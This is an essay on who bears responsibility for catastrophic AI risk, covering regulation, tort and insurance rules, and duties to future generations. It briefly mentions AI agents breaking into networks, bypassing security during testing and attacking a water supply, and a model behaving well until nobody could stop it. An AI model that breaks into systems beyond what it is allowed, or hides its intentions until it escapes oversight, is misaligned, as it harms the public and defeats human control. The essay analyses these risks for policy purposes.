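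Governments can therefore make the same argument as developers, that holding back would only let a rival get ahead. No higher authority can bind rival governments. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race between them could weaken safety practices and their regulation. They also think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which weakens the United States' excuse for not holding back.

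OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta are all American, so the US government could regulate all five without China's agreement. Competition with China might be a reason not to stop them altogether, but it is a much weaker reason not to require audits or incident reports, which needn't slow a company down much.

### The laws that already bind developers

Some governments have accepted part of the duty. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test the models, assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations is in this category. It also has the largest penalties. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with a turnover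 of $20 billion would be $600 million. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

| Law or bill | Who must act | What they must do | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Test models, reduce risks, keep models secure, report serious incidents | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 calculations, with the main duties on those with revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | January 2026 |
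| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| California SB 813 | The state | Designate independent organisations that are qualified to assess AI risks | Passed the legislature by September 2026 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Register and meet standards of independence, transparency and accountability | Passed the legislature by September 2026 |

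Illinois has advanced a similar bill, SB 315. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane groups it with the California and New York laws as part of a common baseline for the most powerful systems. OpenAI calls this pattern "reverse federalism", meaning that states agree on rules that Congress can later adopt.

Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework can face a penalty. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. The framework can also include exceptions. If it lets the developer lower its safeguards when a rival behaves recklessly, a developer that uses the exception properly hasn't broken its framework.

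SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer doesn't have to be the only or main cause. The definition excludes information that is already public in a similar form, but only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't dismiss dangerous instructions from its model just because a competitor's model would supply them too.

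None of these measures makes anyone responsible for the combined risk from all developers. Even the European rules on "systemic risk" require each developer to manage only the risks of its own models. California's emergency services office receives incident reports from every covered developer and must publish yearly summaries from 2027. It could notice a pattern that no single company would see, but it has no duty to limit the combined risk.

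This gap would remain even if the rules for each model were strict. Suppose a law prohibited any model with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Forty models at the limit, with independent risks, would together create a 33% chance of at least one catastrophe. A government that wanted to take responsibility for the total risk would have to lower the limit as the number of models grew, or restrict the number of models.

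### Whether asking for rules is enough

A company that asks for regulation and doesn't get it can say that it did what it could. That may be a fair answer to people who think it should have stopped while its rivals kept going, but it doesn't excuse the company from taking precautions that it could take alone. These include most of what OpenAI wants Congress to require. A developer can hire independent assessors, improve its security and report its incidents even if no competitor does the same.

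OpenAI seems to accept part of this. Lehane says the company is developing its own system for reporting serious incidents before any federal law requires one. Its promise to slow or stop is harder to rely on, because OpenAI itself decides when a risk has become unacceptable. Lehane wants public standards to replace this kind of private rule-making.

A regulator's duty doesn't remove anyone else's. In the invented grid accident, the inspectors were eight months behind. If the electricity company had known this and switched the model on anyway, it could hardly have blamed only the inspectors. AI companies know that regulators are behind, because they say so publicly.

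A supporter of the view might reply that companies should not decide for themselves what the public interest requires, which is a good reason not to give them the final say. But a company that takes more care than the law demands still leaves the public free to decide later. Releasing a catastrophic model before the legislature has voted may take away that choice. Waiting also makes the regulator's job harder. Nat Purser, whose research institute supports mandatory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that their behaviour is becoming harder to understand.

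A company can sincerely support regulation in general and still lobby against a particular bill, because some bills are bad and different state rules can conflict. Matt Schruers leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members have included Google and Meta. He gives the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do it. In May 2026, his group asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, partly because it feared fragmented rules, but the governor signed it.

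When Congress isn't acting, a company that opposes a state bill because Congress should act is in practice supporting no rule, whatever it intends. It then has a much weaker claim to be waiting for governments. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risk, and argued that frontier AI safety was a matter for the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and Congress passed nothing in its place. A year later, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI (2025) warned Newsom about a "patchwork of state rules" and compared it to tangling the Space Race in state regulations. In an accompanying letter, OpenAI asked the state to avoid duplicating the company's European and federal commitments, some of which were voluntary.

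OpenAI has since changed its position. Lehane now says that states should regulate AI until Congress acts, and that OpenAI supports some bills it previously didn't endorse because models have become much more capable. In August 2026, the company asked California to add rules to SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported one expert's view that preventing a catastrophe might be only part of OpenAI's intention. Rules that are expensive to follow can protect established companies from new competitors, although Lehane says the federal rules should exempt startups and small developers.

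A company's support for a rule means more when the rule would burden the company. None of the four California bills that OpenAI endorsed in September directly gives frontier developers a new duty to prevent a catastrophe. SB 813 and AB 1405 concern assessors and auditors, one concerns companies that make synthetic genes, and the other protects children who use chatbots. OpenAI's proposal on break-ins would burden it more. The proposal would legally require developers to promptly notify any organisation whose security their models bypass without permission during testing, if the models then gain access to protected systems or confidential information. OpenAI would have been one of the first companies required to send such a notice, after the attack on Hugging Face.

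## The view that liability law can assign each developer a share

If a developer's model injures someone, the victim can sue under rules much older than AI, so courts can act before Congress does. Supporters of this view think such lawsuits, and the insurance companies buy to cover them, can undo the diffusion of responsibility. A developer that expects to pay for the harm its models do has a selfish reason to be careful, whatever its rivals are doing.

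Gabriel Weil, a law professor and leading defender of the view, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the main problem with frontier AI, that developers impose risks on other people. Other scholars see liability as a stopgap until proper regulation arrives. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts, who judged developers and governing bodies most responsible for dealing with AI's risks, and users and the public most exposed to them. Making developers pay for the public's losses would shift some of the cost to one of the groups the experts considered most responsible.

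Courts have also rejected some of the defenses that developers might raise. In 1928, two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges off New Jersey. Few tugs carried radios then, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) the court held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire started by a railway merged with another fire and burned Anderson's property. The court held that the railway could be liable even if the other fire would have done the same damage by itself. A developer would therefore get little help from showing that its rivals were equally careless, or that either of two models would have caused the disaster alone.

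Victims in the United States usually have to prove negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes applying strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, to frontier AI. The law already applies it to people who use dynamite or keep tigers. Strict liability suits a technology whose makers don't fully understand it, because a victim may be unable to identify the precaution that would have prevented the harm.

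### One attack and five possible developers

Suppose an AI agent breaks into the computers that run a large city's water supply. Three hundred people die, and the losses come to $10 billion. Whoever started the agent has wiped its records. Investigators establish that it ran on a model from one of five developers, but they can't tell which. All five had seen their models break into networks during testing and released them without proper safeguards.

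In an ordinary lawsuit, the families would probably lose against all five developers, because they couldn't show that any particular one was more likely than not to have caused the deaths. American courts have made exceptions in some cases like this.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two men hunting quail fired their shotguns in the direction of a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell which gun it came from. The California Supreme Court decided that since both men had been careless, each had to prove that the pellet wasn't his, a rule known as alternative liability. Neither could, so both were liable for the injury.

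After the attack on the water supply, the same rule would require each of the five developers to prove that it was not responsible. One with complete records of its agents' activity might be able to do so, and the other four would then owe the families $10 billion. Developers would therefore have a reason to keep good records before anything went wrong. But each hunter was 50% likely to have fired the pellet, whereas each developer is on average only 20% likely to be responsible for this attack. Courts also usually expect the victim to sue everyone who might be responsible, which is difficult if one of the five is abroad.

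*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) involved a larger group, the about 200 companies that had made DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, and Sindell later developed tumours, but she couldn't find out which company had made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court wouldn't extend the hunters' rule, because the company responsible might not be among those sued. It created market-share liability instead. If the victim sues companies that together made a substantial share of the drug, each pays in proportion to its own share of the market, unless it proves that it didn't make the pills in question.

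A developer with 40% of the market for AI agents would then pay $4 billion for the water attack, and one with 5% would pay $500 million. If the families couldn't sue a developer with a 20% share, they would lose $2 billion, because the California court later decided that the other companies don't have to make up the difference.

Market share was a fair way to divide liability for DES because every company made the drug to the same formula, but AI models differ. If the smallest developer's model were ten times as likely per use as the others to launch an attack, the chance that it was behind this one would be about 34%, but its developer would still pay only 5% of the damages. New York's highest court refused to apply market-share liability to handguns in 2001, partly because guns aren't interchangeable, and a developer would surely cite that case.

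New York had gone further than California on DES, though. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), its highest court made companies pay according to their share of the national market, even if they could prove they hadn't made the victim's pills, because the court reasoned that each company had put the public at risk. This is unusually close to making a company pay for the risk it created rather than for a harm it caused.

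Joint and several liability lets a victim recover the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers. In *Landers v. East Texas Salt Water Disposal Company* (1952), a landowner alleged that salt water from two companies' pipelines had killed the fish in his lake. The companies had not acted together, and nobody could tell how much of the damage each had caused. The Texas Supreme Court held that each could be liable for the whole loss. A company that pays more than its share can try to recover the excess from the others.

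Joint and several liability can look harsh. After a collision on a Disney World ride, a jury put 1% of the fault on Disney, 14% on the injured woman and 85% on her fiancé. In *Walt Disney World v. Wood* (1987), Disney had to pay her fiancé's share as well as its own, or 86% of her damages. Many states, including Florida, have since restricted the rule.

In the water case, the families would first need something like the hunters' rule, because only one of the five models did the damage. They could then collect the full $10 billion from whichever developer had the money. A rich developer would have a reason to worry about its rivals' carelessness, but a reckless one with no money could leave the others to pay.

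| Rule | Leading case | What the victims need | What a developer with 5% of the market might owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative liability | *Summers v. Tice* | Everyone who might have done it was careless and is in court | $10 billion, unless it clears itself |
| Market-share liability | *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* | The products are alike, and the companies in court made a substantial share of them | $500 million |
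| Joint and several liability | *Landers v. East Texas Salt Water Disposal Company* | Each company helped to cause a harm that nobody can divide | $10 billion, less whatever it recovers from the others |

All three rules make somebody pay when the victims would otherwise get nothing. They also assume that the companies can afford the loss.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion releases a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $100 trillion of harm. The expected loss to the world is $100 billion. But the company can't pay more than it is worth, so its expected payment is at most $1 billion, or 1% of the expected harm. A $5 billion precaution that removes the danger would prevent expected harm worth twenty times its cost, but the company would expect to save money by skipping it.

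Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages it would owe. Damages beyond what the company is worth don't deter it, because past that point a disaster ten times worse costs its owners nothing more. Joint and several liability doesn't solve the problem, because five companies that could each pay 1% of the loss could together pay only 5%.

The example is close to reality. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that investors expected Anthropic to be worth more than $1 trillion. The example may even overstate what a developer could pay, because a company's value would probably collapse after its model caused a catastrophe, long before any court divided up its assets.

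Smaller companies can run out of money much sooner. The chatbot company Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in 2026 while facing lawsuits from families who said its chatbots had encouraged their children to harm or kill themselves. Its owner listed both assets and liabilities of between $50 million and $100 million and hoped to settle all the legal claims through the bankruptcy, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. Character.AI was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month. In some of these cases, families could also turn to Google, a richer company that had licensed Character.AI's technology. Google joined Character.AI in settling several lawsuits earlier that year, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

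Nobody could sue after human extinction, so a company that considered only lawsuits would expect to pay less for causing extinction than for a large accident with survivors.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If a model did modest damage in a way that suggested it could have done far more, a court would make the developer compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages for the uninsurable risk it had taken, meaning the risk of harm too large for anyone to collect damages for. The July attack on Hugging Face is the kind of event such a court might consider.

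In the example of the $1 trillion company, liability fails to cover $99 billion of the expected harm. If the model also has a one-in-two chance of causing a near miss, punitive damages of $198 billion would cover the rest. If the chance is one in ten, the damages would have to be $990 billion, almost everything the company has. At one in 100, they would have to be $9.9 trillion, and the company would be judgment-proof again. The method can work fully only if near misses are at least about a hundred times as likely as the catastrophe, because the catastrophe would do a hundred times as much harm as the company could pay for.

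Weil accepts a limit of this kind, saying that his scheme can deter large disasters only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. If a model behaved perfectly until nobody could stop it, courts would have no near miss to punish.

Developers might also learn to prevent only the near misses. For example, a company could train its agents never to touch hospital computers, to avoid lawsuits from hospitals, without fixing the underlying fault. The discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a post by Weil, acknowledges this danger and suggests setting punitive damages largely by how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the risk of the large one. The principle is sensible, but a jury would struggle to put a number on that reduction.

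The insurance researcher Cristian Trout raises this and other objections in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). He doubts that such damages would make companies more careful, because they would be too noisy a signal of what to fix. He also thinks they might violate the constitutional right to due process. In 2003, the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. After a near miss that did $100 million of damage, nine times the compensation would be $900 million, but the example requires punitive damages of at least $198 billion.

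Trout would prefer the government to insure developers against the largest losses and charge them according to their risk. Each company would know in advance from the price what its conduct was costing, and there would be fewer lawsuits. But the government would need to estimate the same tiny probabilities as the juries in Weil's proposal, though with better experts and more time. Trout also concedes that a government could not pay damages after an extinction either.

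Liability has another gap, which matters more in a race. Suppose one company's progress leads its rivals to hurry and take less care, and a rival's model then causes a disaster. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil says it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to hold the first company liable. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues thought this kind of harm was a large part of the danger. Their estimates, which are opinions rather than measurements, gave competitive dynamics an average 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new precautions. A catastrophe meant over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses.

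Courts sometimes hold one competitor in a race liable for harm that another caused. In *Bierczynski v. Rogers* (1968), two drivers raced on a public road and one of them crashed into another car. The Delaware Supreme Court held both racers liable, including the one who hit nobody. But racing on a public road was itself negligent, whereas no general rule prohibits building AI quickly. A court would need some other reason to treat the developers' competition as a wrong they committed together.

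### Insurance and shared payments

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) draws on the precedent of nuclear power to address several of these problems. It proposes that the developer should bear strict, limited and exclusive liability for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. "Exclusive" means that victims could claim only from the developer and not from its suppliers or customers, so the law would settle in advance who has to pay. The drawback is that customers would have less reason to use the model carefully.

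Developers would also have to buy insurance, so that the money to pay damages existed before an accident. A premium that rises when safeguards are poor would make a company attend to a 1-in-1,000 chance of ruin that it could otherwise ignore for years. Because the insurer's own money would be at stake, it would have reason to study the risk, watch the company and lobby for stricter rules. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in which Weil would propose insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

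Compulsory insurance works best for companies like Character.AI, which have little money of their own, and does less for the largest developers. A company worth $1 trillion already stands to lose that much in damages, so insurance increases what victims can collect only if it covers damages above $1 trillion. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reported that Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. In October 2025, OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. That would pay for 3% of the damage from the hypothetical attack on the water supply.

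By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. However, separate policies for AI risks are starting to appear, much as they did for cyberattacks, and a legal requirement to buy them would increase demand.

The developers could also insure one another through a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers. Each member would lose money when another member's model caused damage, so each would want to inspect the others, and as a developer it would know what to look for. The owners of American nuclear plants insure their own property through a mutual whose premiums depend partly on safety ratings from an industry body.

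A mutual with five members couldn't spread risk very well, though. One large accident could use up all its money, and a flaw shared by the members' models could produce several claims at once. The members might also be lenient with one another, or use the safety rules to keep out new competitors. Politicians are already suspicious of cooperation between AI companies. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, the Republican senator Josh Hawley opposed an antitrust exemption for them and said "No to them colluding any further", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

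The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957, makes competitors share the cost of a nuclear accident. The operator of a nuclear plant buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country has to contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, plus a small surcharge. Operators pay these contributions only after an accident, so they don't need to keep billions of dollars in a fund that may never be used. The insurance and contributions together would provide about $16 billion. The law caps operators' liability at that amount, and Congress has to decide what to do about any further losses.

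Among AI developers, an arrangement like this would cover some of the harm that ordinary liability misses. Suppose that each of five developers has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each must contribute $50 billion if any of them does. Each developer's expected costs would rise by $200 million because of the risk from its four rivals. Helping one rival eliminate its risk would cut the developer's expected costs by $50 million, so each developer would have a financial stake in its rivals' safety.

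The best criticism of Price-Anderson is that its cap is a hidden subsidy. The public carries the risk of any loss above $16 billion, and the operators don't pay for that protection. The Japanese government's estimates of the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident exceed $100 billion. The gap would be far wider for AI, since five developers contributing $50 billion each would cover 0.25% of a $100 trillion loss. A cap might also encourage companies to build dangerous systems that they would avoid if they faced the full cost, and Congress passed the act to encourage private companies to build reactors.

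### The law in December 2026

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to get evidence and to prove that an AI system had caused their loss. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, as Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026) explains. Each EU country's own law still covers most claims that somebody was at fault.

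The new Product Liability Directive did survive, and it covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. According to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that its product was defective if it refuses. A company also can't reduce its liability by blaming a hacker who exploited a weakness in its product. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) says that the directive removes the old limits on total compensation.

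The directive helps more with a long supply chain than with a group of competitors. If victims can't reach the manufacturer, they can turn to an importer, a distributor or sometimes an online platform, so they always have somebody to claim from, according to Mondaq's *Who's Liable Now?* But these parties all handled the same product. After the water attack, the families would still have to show whose model was involved, and the presumptions don't seem designed for that. The city couldn't claim under the directive, because only individual people can.

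Models already on the market stay under the old rules, although a substantial update can bring one under the new ones. The directive also depends on national laws, which some countries were late to adopt. Only Hungary had adopted one by June 2026, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland hadn't published a draft by early December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In Britain, the Law Commission proposed a similar change in October, but its consultation runs until January 2027.

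In the United States, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in October. Their bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their agents if the developers knew, or had reason to know, what the agents could do and failed to add reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Hawley compares AI to any other product, but his bill's standard is closer to negligence than to strict liability. A developer whose own tests had shown its agents breaking into networks would find it hard to claim that it had no reason to know. In November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) called the scope and timing of any new federal AI law uncertain under divided government.

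American lawsuits have so far mostly concerned harm to individual users. *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) reported that by March 2026, OpenAI was fighting more than a dozen lawsuits over deaths and other harms. Florida later sued the company too. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reported that courts have rejected chatbot companies' attempts to rely on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

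The plaintiffs in these cases can draw on a social media verdict. That March, a California jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. She blamed the products' design rather than content posted by other users, and in June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, as Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reported. Meta said it expected to win on appeal. Lawyers suing AI companies make a similar argument about design. But based on profit figures in The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate*, Meta earned more than $6 million in an average hour of 2025, so changing a large company's behavior would take a great many such awards.

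Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a November lawsuit joined by three other groups, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, together. It seeks a court order restraining the companies, not compensation. It quotes their leaders on the danger of catastrophe and alleges that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent their technology from causing harm. If the court issued an order before a catastrophe, it wouldn't matter whether the companies could pay for the damage, and nobody would need to work out whose model had caused it. But the groups would first have to persuade the court that the companies' conduct is unlawful or unfair now. They may also have to show that they themselves have lost money or property, which California requires of private plaintiffs under this law.

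## What is owed to later generations

People who have not been born cannot have lost money or property, so they could never bring a lawsuit like the one against the five companies. They also can't vote, bargain with a developer or retaliate against it. In *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1972) wrote that "the unborn are powerless", and that by the time they can complain, the culprits will be gone. A company that endangers living people risks its reputation and its profits, but it can ignore later generations with almost no risk to either.

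### How one generation passes costs to the next

*A Perfect Moral Storm*, by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006), is the best-known account of this problem for climate change. People who burn coal get the energy at once, but the seas take a very long time to rise in response. Gardiner also cites an estimate that 17% to 33% of the carbon from fossil fuels will still be in the air after 1,000 years, and 7% after 100,000.

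Countries that pollute one another are in a prisoner's dilemma, so each has a reason to accept an agreement with penalties. Gardiner imagines generations that follow one another without overlapping. Almost every generation would prefer that all of them cut their emissions. The first would not, because nobody polluted before it and it gains nothing from later generations' restraint. If the first generation doesn't cut its emissions, the second has less reason to cut its own, and so on. The generations never meet, so they can't sign a treaty, trade favours or punish a cheat. Real generations do overlap, but Gardiner doesn't think this solves the basic problem.

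He also describes "moral corruption". Climate change is so complicated that people can excuse themselves by attending only to the parts that make action look difficult, such as scientific uncertainty or the behaviour of other countries. He suspects that the prisoner's dilemma is popular partly for this reason. The dilemma treats each government as if it represented its citizens for all time, which leaves out the conflict between present and future people.

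Models of an AI race can also leave out later generations. If the two players in Tan's model count only the losses of people now alive, they could reach an agreement that satisfies them both but carries a much larger risk than later generations would want.

### What changes when the danger is close

The long delay between cause and harm may not apply to AI. Amodei's warning about a botnet concerns the next year, and Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk the next decade. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, at 58, writes about his chances of reaching 65 before an AI apocalypse. If these forecasts are right, the people who make the decisions would be among the victims, which gives them a selfish reason for caution that a Victorian mine owner did not have.

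AI developers' interests differ from those of later generations. Suppose an executive of 70 expects to live another 15 years. An AI system has a 20% chance of killing everyone and an 80% chance of curing enough diseases to let her live another 65 years. Launching it raises her remaining life expectancy from 15 years to 52, so it is an excellent bet for her. Later generations would face a 20% chance of never existing, in return for cures they might have had anyway if she had waited. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity.

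Gardiner's account fits some AI catastrophes better than others. Extinction would leave no later generation to pass the harm to. A gradual loss of human control is closer to climate change, because today's companies and customers would enjoy the savings from handing decisions to machines, and their grandchildren might be unable to regain control of those decisions.

### Jonas and the duty to continue

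Jonas thought traditional ethics was inadequate for modern technology because it mostly concerned how people should treat others living at the same time. Immanuel Kant had told people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Jonas pointed out that someone could will the end of humanity without contradicting himself, so Kant's test would not rule it out. He proposed the principle that the effects of an action must be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life".

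The word "genuine" makes the principle more demanding than a duty to avoid extinction. Jonas wanted the world to contain "a mankind worthy of the human name", and a population that lived comfortably but could never again decide anything important might not qualify.

Jonas admitted that his principle has a weak foundation. He thought that only metaphysics could show why humanity ought to continue, and that modern science had undermined the metaphysics. "And here is where I get stuck," he told his audience. Theis (2019), in *The Ethics of Responsibility*, explains that Jonas's later book also relied on metaphysics to say why human beings should exist. Someone who rejects the metaphysics can still care about the future, but needs another reason to call doing so a duty.

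Jonas addressed his principle to public policy because he thought private conduct was too small to affect humanity's survival. That assumption is no longer safe for a company whose leaders say its product could kill everyone. He also held that not knowing a technology's ultimate consequences is itself a reason for restraint. He would therefore have treated Anthropic's inconclusive tests for weapons risks as a reason to pause, whereas Karnofsky took them as a reason not to.

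### Whom a choice wrongs

In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit compares two decisions about nuclear waste. In the first, a lazy technician fails to check a tank, and two centuries later it leaks and kills thousands of people. Those people would have been born whether or not he checked it, so he has clearly made things worse for them.

In the second, a community chooses an energy policy that raises living standards for two centuries but then causes a similar disaster. Such a large policy affects whom people marry and when they conceive children, and a child conceived in a different month would be a different person. After two centuries, nobody alive would have existed under the safer policy. Parfit asks how many people could truly say that they would have been born even if railways had never been invented. If the victims' lives were worth living until the disaster, the policy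 was not worse for any of them.

This is the non-identity problem. Anyone who thinks an act can be wrong only if it is worse for somebody has to accept that the risky policy wronged nobody. Parfit rejects that view. He imagines two medical programmes, each of which would reduce the number of children born with a certain disability by 1,000 a year. One treats women during pregnancy, so the same children are born healthy. The other persuades women to wait two months before conceiving, so different children are born. Parfit thinks the programmes are equally worthwhile, although only the first makes any particular child better off.

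The obvious alternative, judging outcomes by their total wellbeing no matter whose it is, leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*. A vast population whose lives were barely worth living could count as better than a smaller one whose lives were very good. Philosophers have proposed many solutions to both problems but haven't settled on one.

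AI could change daily life as much as railways did, and so affect which people are born. Someone living a confined but bearable life under machine control in 2226 couldn't complain that she would have been better off if developers had waited, because she would then never have been born. If humanity were extinct by that time, nobody would be alive to complain.

A developer still can't use the non-identity problem to excuse a gamble with extinction. A catastrophe in the next ten years would kill billions of people who are already alive, and they would be victims in the same sense as the technician's. The problem instead affects how much worse extinction is than those deaths alone. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated that sudden extinction would cut an average of about 40 years from each existing life. He thought this would be a disaster comparable with world poverty or disease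 if only existing people count, but incomparably worse if all possible later lives count too.

### What a discount rate does

Economists often give a future loss less weight the later it occurs. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a loss in *t* years counts for 1 ÷ 1.03^*t* of its full size. Applying this rate to the deaths of 8 billion people gives these figures.

| Years until the deaths | Share of full weight | Equivalent deaths today |
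|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 6 billion |
| 50 | 23% | 1.8 billion |
| 100 | 5% | 416 million |
| 200 | 0.3% | 22 million |
| 400 | 0.0007% | 59,000 |

The discount rate has little effect on the weight given to deaths in a catastrophe only a few years away, but a huge effect on the weight given to everything that extinction would prevent afterwards. If humanity would otherwise last forever, with every year as good as this one, a 3% rate makes that whole future worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and almost 95% of its value comes from the first century.

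In another chapter of the same work, Parfit calls such a rate indefensible when it applies to people's lives and welfare. He argues that most of the reasons for it concern something other than time. For example, distant predictions are more likely to be wrong, but then one should discount them for being unlikely, and a 3% annual rate is a poor measure of how unlikely they are. If other disasters had a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving the next century. That uncertainty would justify counting a loss a century from now at 90% of its full value, rather than the 5% that a 3% rate implies.

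Another argument is that compensating a future victim costs less today because money invested now will grow. Parfit replies that this matters only if somebody will pay the compensation, and nobody could compensate an extinct species. Later people may also be richer, which is a reason not to make sacrifices just to enrich them further, but greater wealth would not make up for their being killed.

Supporters of discounting also fear that without it, the enormous number of future people could justify any sacrifice today. Parfit would instead set a direct limit on what one generation has to give up. A discount rate is a bad way to set that limit because it can favour preventing a small disaster soon over a large one later, even when both cost the same to prevent.

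The remaining argument is harder to dismiss. Most people think it is permissible to care more about their own children than about strangers, and perhaps more about their grandchildren than about people in the thirtieth century. Parfit answers that this partiality should level off after a few generations instead of shrinking forever. He adds that it doesn't permit grave harm to strangers, just as the US government could not justify moving nuclear tests to the Indian Ocean by saying that the fallout would kill only foreigners. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, contends that neither reply succeeds. But the second seems right for an AI developer, which would be endangering later people rather than just declining to help them.

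### What later people lose from delay

Caution could also harm later people. If AI would cure diseases, slower development would leave some people born in the meantime to die of them. Bostrom considered a more extreme version, in which advanced technology would let humanity settle other star systems. By his lowest estimate, more than ten trillion possible lives are lost for each second of delay.

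He concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though that sounds like an argument for the greatest possible hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction would waste all of it. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same reasoning, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by one in 100 million.

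The case for speed is much stronger if only existing people count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient deciding whether to have dangerous heart surgery, and notes that 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 by stopping ageing. If *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone, launching it immediately raises life expectancy compared with never launching it when

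(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If AI could extend life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety improves, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly.

In this model, a 3% discount rate makes the best launch date later, because most of the extra years of life are far away while the risk of dying in the launch is immediate. The effect can reverse if life after the launch would be much better than life now, since impatient people would then want that better life sooner.

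Bostrom leaves an analysis that includes future generations for later work, though he doesn't claim that only existing people matter. His result therefore can't show that hurrying would be good for later generations. The best argument for hurrying on their behalf is that waiting has its own dangers. Suppose other threats, such as nuclear war, have a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, and an AI launch today would be 80% safe. Waiting a year would improve humanity's chances only if it made the launch at least 80.08% safe. Bostrom also summarises Aschenbrenner's 2020 argument that humanity can already build doomsday technologies but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. If so, faster growth might increase the chance of long-term survival even if it added to the danger at first.

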